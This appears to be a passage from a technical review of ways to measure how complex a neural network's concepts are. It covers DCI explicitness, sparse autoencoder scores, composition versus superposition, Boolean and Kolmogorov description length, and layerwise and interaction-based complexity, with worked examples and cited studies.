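*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) adds two scores to the framework and reverses informativeness so that 1 is best. *Size* is $K/L$, the number of concepts divided by the number of features. *Explicitness* measures how powerful a probe has to be to read the concepts.

To measure explicitness, they train probes of increasing capacity, such as deeper and deeper decision trees, and plot the prediction loss against capacity. Let $A_j$ be the area between this curve and the lowest loss it reaches. Then

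$$E_j=1-\frac{A_j}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell^{b}-\ell^{*})}$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell^b$ is the loss from guessing and $\ell^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Suppose guessing "red crown" gives a loss of 1, and trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 give losses of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The area is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the denominator is 1, so explicitness is 0.4. If the shallowest tree already had a loss of 0, explicitness would be 1.

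Explicitness captures something that spread and sharing do not. Eastwood and colleagues used an invertible linear transformation to mix all the concepts almost evenly into every feature of an artificial representation. In theory, its completeness and disentanglement are 0, but its informativeness and explicitness are 1 because a linear probe can undo the mixing exactly. By a count of large weights, this representation is about as complex as possible, yet a concept can be read from it with one weighted sum.

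Explicitness also depends on the probe. On photographs of a robot arm, the mixed representation scored 1.0 with neural-network probes (the simplest were linear) but 0.72 with random forests. Trees split on one feature at a time, so they need many splits to approximate a weighted sum.

Across 30 learned representations, explicitness correlated with performance on new tasks at 0.96 for neural-network probes and 0.88 for random forests. For neural-network probes, completeness and disentanglement correlated much more weakly. The high correlations for explicitness are less impressive because it measures almost exactly the ability those tasks required. The tasks were weighted sums and thresholds of the same concepts, and the researchers solved them with low-capacity probes.

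### Scores for sparse autoencoders

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied these scores to sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 380,000 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each with four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of autoencoder they tested, but completeness was low. Most features were therefore sensitive to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe's accuracy generally stopped improving after about ten features.

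The count of ten shows how few features are enough, while the completeness score describes how a probe with access to all the features divides importance among them. Some of the Pythia dictionaries have roughly 5,000 features, judging by their reported sparsity. In a dictionary of that size, ten equally important features would give a completeness of 0.73, so a low score suggests that importance is spread over many more than ten.

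The high disentanglement score may partly reflect the large number of features. In simulations with five concepts, Joshi and colleagues found that the disentanglement of a linearly mixed representation rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of concepts, even though the features were still mixtures. One likely reason is that a larger set of mixtures contains some that happen to be close to a single concept, and the probe gives those the most weight. The high score came from 5,000 features for four concepts, a ratio above 1,000. The number of features is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the language models' original activations also have far more dimensions than there are concepts, and their scores were lower.

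Mueller and colleagues then tested whether changing one feature changes only one concept. For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", they found the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its highest activation in training. Probes on the model's last layer measured how far the log-odds of every concept value moved. *Selectivity* is the change in the intended value divided by the total change in the values of other concepts. When the concepts were only weakly correlated in the training data, the averages were:

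| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of activations | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Keeps the largest activations | 0.84 | 0.45 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. But if that total covers all seven to nine values of the other three concepts, the intended value moves at least twice as far as the average unintended one. Setting a feature to five times its maximum is also a drastic change, and a smaller one might be more selective.

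Even so, the result separates two ideas that the word "entangled" usually combines. A feature can respond to one concept in the input and still affect other concepts when someone changes the feature. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the features detecting a concept in the input are mostly different from those controlling it in the output. An importance matrix describes detection, so measuring disentanglement can't replace an experiment that changes the features.

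When the researchers changed two features at once, the effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. The side effects therefore arose because each feature affected several concepts by itself, not because the features interacted.

### Composition and superposition

Equal spread can also come from two different ways of representing a concept. Olah (2023), in the informal note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, argues that people use "distributed" for both. In *composition*, the model represents something through meaningful parts, such as "green" and "square" for a green square. In *superposition*, it represents unrelated things with overlapping sets of neurons. The 1986 definition of a distributed representation covers both.

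Olah borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who compared codes that represent coloured shapes using neurons that are either on or off. Four colours and four shapes give 16 combinations. Three of the codes work as follows.

| Code | Neurons needed | Neurons active for one coloured shape |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | 1 |
| One neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | 2 |
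| An arbitrary on-off pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | 0 to 4 |

The eight-neuron code uses composition and the four-neuron code uses superposition, although the codes seem to form a scale from local to distributed. Composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. Four on-off neurons have 16 possible states, which can represent either four features that occur in any combination or 16 items that never occur together. Composition is easier to understand, because a person can learn what eight neurons mean and work out all 16 combinations.

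A count of large weights does not distinguish composition from superposition, and neither does completeness or disentanglement. Suppose two models each have four features, and in both models every concept depends equally on two features.

| Features used | Model with composition | Model with superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | red crown | red crown |
| 1 and 4 | red wing | brake light |
| 2 and 3 | black crown | piano key |
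| 2 and 4 | black wing | tennis court |

The two models have identical importance matrices. Every concept has a count of two, and completeness and disentanglement are both 0.5. But in the model with composition, the features mean "red", "black", "crown" and "wing", whereas feature 1 in the other model can't be described more simply than "red crown or brake light".

If a researcher tested the composition model on the concepts "red", "black", "crown" and "wing" instead, both scores would be 1. The features look entangled only because the original list named combinations but not their parts. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat a neuron's polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary.

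The opposite mistake is possible with the 16-neuron code. A linear probe can find "red" by giving equal weight to the four neurons for red shapes, which makes the count four. Olah doubts that such a network should count as having a "red" feature. The probe combines the four neurons, but the network may never do so itself.

Many networks probably combine composition and superposition. In another of Thorpe's codes, one pair of neurons represents "green" and another represents "square", and each neuron also helps to represent other colours or shapes. A green square activates four neurons, because it has two parts and superposition spreads each part over two neurons. Treating each pair as a single direction reduces the count to two, one for the colour and one for the shape.

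One way to tell the strategies apart is to check what the concepts that share a feature have in common, then test the feature on a new combination. If feature 1 represents "red", it should respond to a red tail even if no concept on the list mentions tails. There is no reason to expect that response if the feature just happens to be used for both red crowns and brake lights.

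## Complexity as the length of a description

The composition model and the superposition model have identical counts, but the composition model takes fewer words to describe. A rival definition builds on this difference and measures a concept's complexity by its *description length*, the size of its shortest statement in a fixed language. Long before anyone tried this idea on language models, psychologists tested it on people, using categories small enough to check by hand.

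### Six ways to divide eight birds

Suppose birds differ only in whether they have a red crown, a barred wing and a long tail. That makes eight possible birds, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them as the members of a category. Many of the 70 have the same logical form. For example, "birds with a red crown" and "birds without a long tail" both depend on a single feature. If we ignore which feature plays which role, and whether a category requires its presence or absence, only six types remain.

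| Type | A category of this type | Features it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| I | Has a red crown | 1 |
| II | Has a red crown or a barred wing, but not both | 2 |
| III | If long-tailed, has a barred wing; if short-tailed, has a red crown | 3 |
| IV | Has at least two of the three features | 3 |
| V | Has a red crown, with the answer reversed for birds that have both a barred wing and a long tail | 3 |
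| VI | Has exactly one of the features, or all three | 3 |

Type II is *exclusive-or*. Type VI is *parity*, because membership depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even.

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared how hard people find the six types. *The Acquisition of Boolean Concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013) describes the experiments, some of which used geometrical shapes and others everyday objects. In the first study, participants saw one object at a time, guessed whether it belonged to the category, and gradually learned which objects did. In two later studies, they saw all the objects already sorted, and had to remember the category and formulate a rule for it. In every study, type I was the easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Other researchers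 have replicated this order many times.

Counting the features that matter explains the first part of the order of difficulty, since type I needs one feature, type II needs two and the rest need three. It can't explain why parity is harder than types III, IV and V.

### Shortest formulas

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, proposed that the difficulty of learning a category increases with its *Boolean complexity*, the length of the shortest formula that defines the category using only "and", "or" and "not". Length is measured in *literals*, and each mention of a feature, with or without "not", counts as one literal.

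Write $R$, $B$ and $L$ for red crown, barred wing and long tail, and $R'$ for the absence of a red crown. Letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". A formula can always list the four members in full, which takes 12 literals. For type I, most of that list is redundant:

$$RBL+RBL'+RB'L+RB'L' = R(B+B')(L+L') = R$$

The category's formula shrinks from 12 literals to one, and the formula for exclusive-or shrinks to $RB'+R'B$, which has four. The formula for parity shrinks only to $R(BL+B'L')+R'(BL'+B'L)$, which has ten, because changing any one feature always changes the answer, so no feature ever becomes irrelevant. The lengths Feldman gave for types I to VI were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty exactly.

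He then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four members. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. Participants saw all the objects sorted into examples and non-examples, for 20 seconds if the category had four members, and then classified each object from memory. Each type appeared in two versions, one with the smaller group as the examples and one with the larger group, except for the original six types, where the two groups are the same size.

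Accuracy fell as formulas grew longer, and people did better on the version of a concept type in which the examples, rather than the non-examples, were the smaller group. Formula length and version together explained about half of the variance in accuracy. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute almost 20 per cent of the variance to version, which leaves roughly 30 per cent for length. Within families of types, length explained between 37 and 98 per cent of the variance after averaging over versions. However, two of the six families contain only three types each, and a straight line fits three points easily.

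### Weight counts for the same six types

We can also use the six types to test a count of large weights exactly. We code each feature as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, code membership the same way, and fit a linear readout to all eight birds by least squares. Because the features are uncorrelated across the birds, each weight is the share of members among birds with the feature minus the share among birds without it. In type IV, three of the four red-crowned birds are members, compared with one of the other four, so "red crown" has a weight of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In type II, two of the four red-crowned birds are members and so are two of the other four, so the weight is 0.

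| Type | Weights for $R$, $B$, $L$ | Nonzero weights | Variance explained | Feldman's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| II | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| III | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 50% | 6 |
| IV | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 6 |
| V | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 25% | 6 |
| VI | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

Parity and exclusive-or tie as the simplest of the six types by weight count. For both, every weight is zero and the readout predicts 0.5 for every bird. Fitting with cross-entropy, as bottleneck models do, also gives zero weights for both. Checking the readout's accuracy would reveal that it had failed, but wouldn't measure how complex the category is. Type V has the same count as type I, and its readout is partly right, so a researcher could easily conclude that wings and tails don't matter.

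The counts change if the readout can also use products of features. If we code presence as +1 and absence as −1, and membership in the same way, parity is $R\times B\times L$ and exclusive-or is $-R\times B$. With all products available, the number of nonzero weights for types I to VI is 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Parity is now as simple as "has a red crown", and "at least two of the three" is among the most complex. A deep network may well compute such products in its earlier layers, so a low count in the last layer could come from a category that people find very hard. The count depends on which features we start from, as it does when we rotate the axes.

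A weight count is a rough description length in a language that can express only weighted sums of the chosen features. If a bottleneck model has 671 concepts, identifying one of them takes about 9.4 bits. A class with five nonzero weights, each stored in 8 bits, therefore takes about 87 bits to describe, and each extra weight adds about 17. This language cannot express parity unless someone adds a suitable feature. The language of "and", "or" and "not" can express every category, but its description lengths have problems too.

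### Are the formulas the shortest?

Some of Feldman's formulas are longer than necessary. His formula for "at least two of the three" amounts to $R(B+L)+R'BL$, which has six literals. The $R'$ is redundant, since a bird with a barred wing and a long tail is a member whatever its crown looks like. Removing the $R'$ leaves $R(B+L)+BL$, which has five literals. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, shortened the formulas for the six types by a more systematic method and found that the corrected lengths no longer predict the order of difficulty.

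The table compares Feldman's lengths with the corrected ones that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give, and with two alternatives.

| Measure | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lengths | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Corrected lengths | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Shortest lengths if exclusive-or is allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of mental models | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

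With the corrected lengths, type III is as simple as type II, although people find it harder. Types III, IV and V also have different lengths despite being about equally difficult. Type I still has the shortest description and parity the longest.

Allowing exclusive-or as a connective is more damaging to Feldman's explanation. Parity can then be written as "$R$ xor $B$ xor $L$", which has three literals and is shorter than types III and IV. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to allow "or" but forbid "or else". The explanation therefore depends on a choice of connectives that Feldman's theory doesn't justify.

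There is also little evidence that people build minimal formulas. When participants worked out which positions of three switches turned on a light, only 2 per cent of their descriptions were minimal. Many used words outside Boolean logic, such as "in the same position", or described the number of switches that were on. Such words can make a category easy. For example, "all on or all off" is short in English but needs six literals as a formula.

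Goodwin and Johnson-Laird prefer to count *mental models*, the separate cases left after removing irrelevant features from the list of members. Type III leaves two cases, short-tailed birds with red crowns and long-tailed birds with barred wings. Parity leaves four, because none of its members can be merged. This count explains 57 per cent of the variance in Feldman's results. It has its own weakness, since it gives types II and III the same score of two, and the comparison comes from supporters of the theory. But the result suggests that a count could still be useful if it covered the alternatives in a rule, which a list of features with large weights doesn't show.

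### Language models and an invented word

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) tested whether language models also find longer rules harder. They invented the word "bnik" and gave it a hidden numerical meaning, such as "less than half". A prompt might state that Alice has 10 of 15 apples, and whether she therefore has "bnik of the apples". After 20 labelled examples, half of them positive, the model had to label a new case.

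The rules came from a small logical grammar with equality, inequality, "greater than", "less than", multiplication, "and" and "or". The researchers measured a rule's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest expression. "Less than 5" has one operator. "Between 5 and 10" has three, because it joins two comparisons with "and". They generated rules from shortest to longest and discarded any that was nearly the same as a shorter one. Otherwise a model that had learned "more than 5" would score almost perfectly on "more than 5 but not 7", and the longer rule would look easy to learn.

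They tested 18 rules at each of five lengths, from one operator to five, on four models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2 families. Average accuracy fell with length in all four models, from 83 to 66 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and from 90 to 74 per cent for Qwen2 72B, the largest. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The correlations between length and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but each rests on only five averages, and the one for Qwen2 72B narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065).

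The groups also differ in whether their rules use fractions. According to a follow-up, *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models* (Wang, 2025), rules with two operators compare a number with a fraction of the total, as in "more than half". Rules with four operators, and some with five, also include fractions, while rules with one or three use only fixed numbers. Part of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from the arithmetic with fractions. Testing rules of equal length with and without fractions would help separate the effect of fractions from that of length.

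The follow-up also compared "more than" and "less than" a given fraction, which have the same length, counted in operators. K2-65B, another language model, was less accurate on average with "less than". The gap appeared at all five training stages Wang tested and tended to be larger at the earlier ones. People show a similar asymmetry. One explanation is that "less than" contains a hidden negation, so people process it as "not more than".

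Wang considers changing the grammar so that "less than" becomes the longer expression. This would fit the new result, but Wang acknowledges that it would also require repeating the main experiment, which might then come out differently. If researchers can choose the grammar after seeing which rules are hard, length can explain almost any result. Neither study measured features inside the models, so it is still unknown whether longer rules use more of them.

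### Green and grue

The choice of grammar raises a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in the 1950s. He defined an object as *grue* if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. If the date is the start of 2030, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first predicts that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

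The definition of "grue" is longer than that of "green" only in a language that takes green and blue as basic, so its length alone is not a good reason to reject it. For stones that are all either green or blue, let $G$ mean green and $E$ mean examined before 2030. Then grue is $GE+G'E'$, which has four literals, compared with one for green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define green as $UE+U'E'$, where $U$ means grue. For them, green would be the concept that needs four literals and mentions a date, since they already have a word for grue.

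Grue is a type II category, true when "green" and "examined before 2030" are both true or both false. The weight count therefore also depends on which features are used as inputs. Suppose the four combinations of colour and date are equally common. A linear readout from $G$ (green) and $E$ (examined before 2030) gives green one nonzero weight and grue none, while a readout from $U$ (grue) and $E$ does the reverse.

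People can see whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but they need the date to tell whether it is grue. This is a good reason to treat green as basic, but it comes from human eyesight, not from the lengths of the definitions. For a neural network, the equivalent evidence would be about which variables the network has.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used how hard concepts are to learn to infer which logical operations are basic in human thought. If exclusive-or were basic, "circle or blue, but not both" should be about as easy to learn as "circle or blue". If it is harder, people probably build exclusive-or out of other operations. The researchers asked 1,596 people to learn an alien word, "wudsy", from labelled sets of coloured shapes. The word had one of 108 hidden meanings. "Circle or blue" was in the easiest third of these,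 and the exclusive version was in the middle third.

They then compared several languages by how well each predicted people's answers during learning. The smallest possible language has just one connective, "not both", which can express every Boolean rule, but even "circle or blue" takes four literals in it. People's answers fitted a richer language better, with several overlapping connectives and with words such as "every" and "some" applied to objects. This is useful evidence about which language to use for people classifying shapes, but it doesn't show that the same language suits a bird classifier, or even a person looking at birds.

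### Why the choice of language matters less for long descriptions

A theorem about computer programs seems to offer a way out. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A *universal* programming language is one that can express any computation. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

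$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$, which is a program that reads any $V$ program and runs it. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest $V$ program for $x$ gives a $U$ program for $x$, so $K_U(x)$ is at most $K_V(x)$ plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped. The constant $c$ is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, so it depends on the two languages but not on $x$.

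Piantadosi and colleagues note that this comes close to solving Goodman's problem, because the measure is arbitrary only up to an additive constant. For long descriptions, the constant may hardly matter. If $c$ is 1,000 bits and an object takes a million bits to describe, changing the language changes the object's complexity by at most 0.1 per cent.

The six types are at the opposite extreme. Numbering all 70 categories takes only seven bits, so the differences in length between them can be far smaller than the constant, and the theorem then allows any order of complexity. It is easy to build a universal language that makes parity the simplest category. Given any universal language $U$, the new language uses the one-bit program "0" to print the table for parity, and it runs any program that starts with "1" by treating the remaining bits as a $U$ program. It can still compute everything $U$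 can, and the shortest program for every other object is only one bit longer. Parity's shortest program is now a single bit, and the same construction would work for grue.

The theorem doesn't apply to Boolean formulas, because they can't express every computation. Parity of $n$ features takes $n$ literals if exclusive-or is allowed. With only "and", "or" and "not", it takes 4 literals for two features, 16 for four and 64 for eight, so the gap between the two languages has no upper limit. Kolmogorov complexity is also hard to use in practice, because no program can compute it for every object. Finding a short program shows that an object is simple, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is complex.

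### Bits under a human prior

We can also base the language on what people already know. A *prior* is a set of probabilities assigned to possible descriptions before seeing any evidence. A description with probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits, so more familiar and expected ideas take fewer bits.

For simple rules, researchers can write such a prior down. Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) modelled learners who weigh how well each rule fits the examples against its prior probability, which comes from a grammar. Suppose, for example, that a rule is a single feature with probability 1/2, or an "and" or an "or" of two smaller rules with probability 1/4 each, and that each of three features is equally likely. Then "red crown" has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and takes 2.6 bits to describe. "Red crown and barred wing" has a probability of 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/144 and takes 7.2 bits.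 Longer rules generally take more bits, but the number also depends on which operations they use. If people use "and" more readily than "or", the grammar can give "and" a higher probability. Piantadosi and colleagues estimated probabilities of this kind from their participants' answers.

The same idea could in principle apply to a whole network. Suppose a language model with 100 billion parameters has an average loss of 2 nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits of information, and lower loss means better predictions.) Suppose also that a person using a 300-kilobyte manual could make predictions with a loss of 2.5 nats. The manual's length, 2.4 million bits, would be an upper estimate of how complex that much of the model's performance is for people. Because of the extra half a nat, the person would typically give the correct token about 61 per cent of the probability that the model gives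 it.

This measure is closer than a weight count to what people usually want from an explanation, but it doesn't specify whose prior to use or how to turn a text into bits. An ornithologist might need two words to describe a feature that would take a beginner a paragraph. A file's size depends on its format, while the text's probability under a language model depends on the model and its training data. The shortest encoding might also be unreadable, so a low bit count wouldn't guarantee that anyone could use the manual.

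Complexity also depends on the required level of performance. Lowering the loss from 2.5 nats to 2.1 might take another 300 kilobytes or another 300 gigabytes, and a single figure for complexity doesn't show which. Networks may also rely on patterns that take little space to store as weights but are very long to put into words. A human prior would assign those patterns a high complexity even if the network computes them in a few steps.

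## Complexity as the work of computing a concept

Some researchers measure a concept's complexity by the work needed to compute it, such as how many layers the network needs or how many parts of the input it has to combine, rather than by the length of its description. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn parity, lists several definitions of simplicity and predicts that they are highly correlated, except on carefully constructed functions. A count of large weights agrees with such definitions only in special cases.

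### What each layer makes available

Encrypting a photograph keeps all of its information, since anyone with the key can recover the original. By the standard definition, the encrypted file therefore has as much mutual information with "red crown" as the photograph does, although a simple classifier could do nothing with it. *Usable information*, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, counts only what a restricted set of decoders $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

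$$I_{\mathcal V}(x\to z)=H_{\mathcal V}(z)-H_{\mathcal V}(z\mid x)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(z)$ is the lowest average loss a decoder in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when it predicts the feature $z$ without seeing the input $x$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(z\mid x)$ is the lowest average loss when it sees $x$.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, use this to score features by how early a network makes them available. They fit a linear probe at each of $n$ layers and define

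$$K(z,x)=1-\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal V}\big(f_\ell(x)\to z\big)$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ holds the activations at layer $\ell$. With their probes, usable information equals the feature's variance times $R^2$, the share of that variance that the probe predicts. For a feature with a variance of 1, $K$ is therefore one minus the average $R^2$. Suppose probes at four layers predict "sky" with an $R^2$ of 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, and "insect legs" with 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Then $K$ is 0.1 for "sky" and 0.65 for "insect legs". (One passage in the paper describes the scale the other way round, but the formula and the appendix both make 1 the complex end.)

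They applied the measure to a ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using a dictionary of 10,000 features for the last layer before the output. The simplest features included sky, sea, lines, background blur and watermarks, and the most complex included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. A ResNet has *residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output so that information can skip the block's computation. Simple features reached the end of the network mostly through these connections, while the network built complex ones gradually over many blocks.

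Complex features also tended to appear later in training. The correlation between a feature's complexity and the point in training when a probe could first read it was about 0.5.

The results on importance are more directly relevant to counting. Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance as its average absolute contribution to a class score. Importance had no clear relation to complexity after the first pass through the training data, but after 90 passes the important features were mostly simple. By then, average complexity had risen and levelled off across all features but had fallen among the most important 1 per cent. The researchers compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers.

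The evidence that individual features settle is indirect. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features at each stage, so the top 1 per cent may not be the same features throughout. Features that occur often also have higher average contributions. And $K$ is based on the assumption that every layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which Fel and colleagues concede is clearly false early in training.

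If important features are mostly simple, a short list of the largest contributions will tend to leave out complex features. Most complex features mattered little individually, but accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers removed the most complex ones in stages. A count of large contributions can therefore be low partly because it omits many small contributions from the features that took the most work to compute.

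Fel and colleagues also compared complexity with how many neurons each feature is spread over. They measured spread with the *Hoyer score*, which for a feature's direction $d$ over $n$ neurons is

$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(d)=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

The score is 1 if the direction uses a single neuron and 0 if it uses all of them equally. It had no clear relationship with $K$, so in this network, counting the large entries in a feature's direction would be a poor measure of how much computation the feature needs.

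Work on other networks supports the order from simple to complex, with some exceptions. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) examined vision transformers, another type of image network, and scored the complexity of the images that most activate each neuron. The scores rose steadily from layer to layer in every model except DINOv2, where they peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again at the end. For language models, *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) reports that probes could handle simpler tasks in shallow layers but typically needed deeper layers for more complex ones.

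A probe can also succeed at an early layer without learning the concept. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes to detect concepts such as ambition in text given to the language model Llama-3-8B. A probe on the average of the word embeddings, before the model had processed any context, reached 87 per cent accuracy on ambition, while a probe on the final token's embedding alone was close to chance. The paper concludes that the probes are not learning the concepts themselves. One likely explanation is that they detect telltale vocabulary. Ambition would then count as simple under a layerwise score, even if recognising it without those words took many layers.

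### Interactions among parts of an input

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, measure complexity without probing the network's layers. Their method, developed in Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, hides parts of the input and records how the output changes. Let $v(x_T)$ be the output when only the parts in the set $T$ are visible and fixed baseline values replace the rest. The AND interaction of a set $S$ is

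$$I_{\mathrm{and}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

The number of parts in $S$ is the interaction's *order*, which the group uses as its complexity. For two image patches, one with the crown and one with the bill, the formula becomes

$$I_{\mathrm{and}}(\text{crown, bill})=v(\text{both})-v(\text{crown})-v(\text{bill})+v(\text{neither})$$

This is the part of the output that the patches produce only in combination. The table gives it for four invented scores.

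| Rule for the score | Neither | Crown | Bill | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In a linear readout, every AND interaction between two or more concepts is zero, and each single concept has an interaction equal to its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline. The number of nonzero interactions therefore equals the number of nonzero contributions measured from the baseline. The two counts differ for the last rule, exclusive-or, where the best linear weights are zero but the interaction is the largest in the table.

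Ren and colleagues also use OR interactions, because representing "either of two inputs is enough" takes three AND interactions (1, 1 and −1) but only one OR interaction. They split the output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all interactions.

Before training, the strongest interactions in their networks had medium orders. This may be partly because there are more medium-sized sets. With ten image patches, 252 of the 1,024 possible sets contain five patches and only ten contain one. In the first phase of training, medium-order and high-order interactions faded and low-order ones grew. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of steadily higher order. This phase began at about the time the gap between training and test loss started to widen, which the group interprets as the start of overfitting. The pattern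 appeared in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes.

The group claims more broadly that low-order interactions generalise better. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) offers a proof that the inconsistency of interactions usually grows exponentially with their order. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) found that the interactions in training and test samples overlap less at higher orders. According to *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), the interactions that generalise usually weaken as order rises, while those that don't are concentrated at medium orders.

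*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared networks dominated by low-order interactions with those dominated by high-order ones. The low-order networks fitted their training data less well, with losses of 0.06 to 0.23 versus 0.002 to 0.03 for the high-order networks. But they had smaller gaps between training and test loss (0.38 to 1.75 versus 0.61 to 3.35) and were more accurate on inputs altered to cause mistakes (29 to 45 per cent versus 2 to 22 per cent).

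These results make order useful for studying overfitting, but it is less convincing as a measure of how much work a concept takes to compute. Order depends on how the researcher divides the input, so a red crown that fills one patch may have order one, while the same crown cut into four patches may have order four. Order also depends on the baseline values, and hiding patches creates images unlike any in the training data.

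The mathematical guarantees are also limited. Ren and colleagues prove that the interactions reproduce the network's output however the input is masked. This follows algebraically for any function, so it doesn't show that the network computes its answer from those interactions. Their theorem that few interactions are large assumes, among other things, that the network has no highly complex interactions.

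Another problem with allowing both AND and OR is that the same output can have more than one equally good decomposition. The first rule in the table gives one point for the crown and one for the bill, which is equivalent to one point for "crown and bill" plus one for "crown or bill". Both versions use two interactions with a total size of 2, so minimising the total doesn't choose between them. Yet the interactions are all of order one in the first version and order two in the second. The 2023 paper acknowledges that it is hard to call interactions a first-principles explanation of a network.

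### Harder features on fewer units

If using more units meant doing more computation, a hard feature should depend on more units than an easy one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks that can be used to test this directly. The main network takes a list of yes-or-no inputs and outputs two features. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is the parity of four others. The remaining inputs are noise.

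The network's last hidden layer has 64 units, and a separate linear readout computes each answer from them. The network learned to compute both features perfectly on new examples. The two features therefore play the same role from the last hidden layer onward, and they differ only in how much computation comes before that layer.

To measure sparsity, the researchers scaled each unit to a variance of 1 and fitted a logistic regression that reads the feature from the units. They converted the absolute weights $|w_j|$ into shares and computed an entropy-based score:

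$$p_j=\frac{e^{|w_j|}}{\sum_k e^{|w_k|}},\qquad \text{sparsity}=1-\frac{-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j}{\ln 64}$$

The score has the same form as completeness and converts to an effective count in the same way. A score of 0.10 would mean about 42 units and a score of 0.25 about 23.

Harder features had noticeably higher sparsity, even when the network learned the hard feature first. Counting contributing units would therefore wrongly rank the parity of four inputs as simpler than a copy of one input.

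The size of this effect is uncertain, because the exponential makes the score depend on the overall size of the weights. If only one of the 64 units has a nonzero weight, the sparsity is 0.004 when that weight is 1 and 0.99 when it is 10. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explains over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5 per cent. A probe probably needs larger weights to read the weaker signal, which would raise the hard feature's sparsity even if the probe used the same number of units for both features. Dividing each absolute weight by the sum of the absolute weights, instead of using the exponential, would avoid this.

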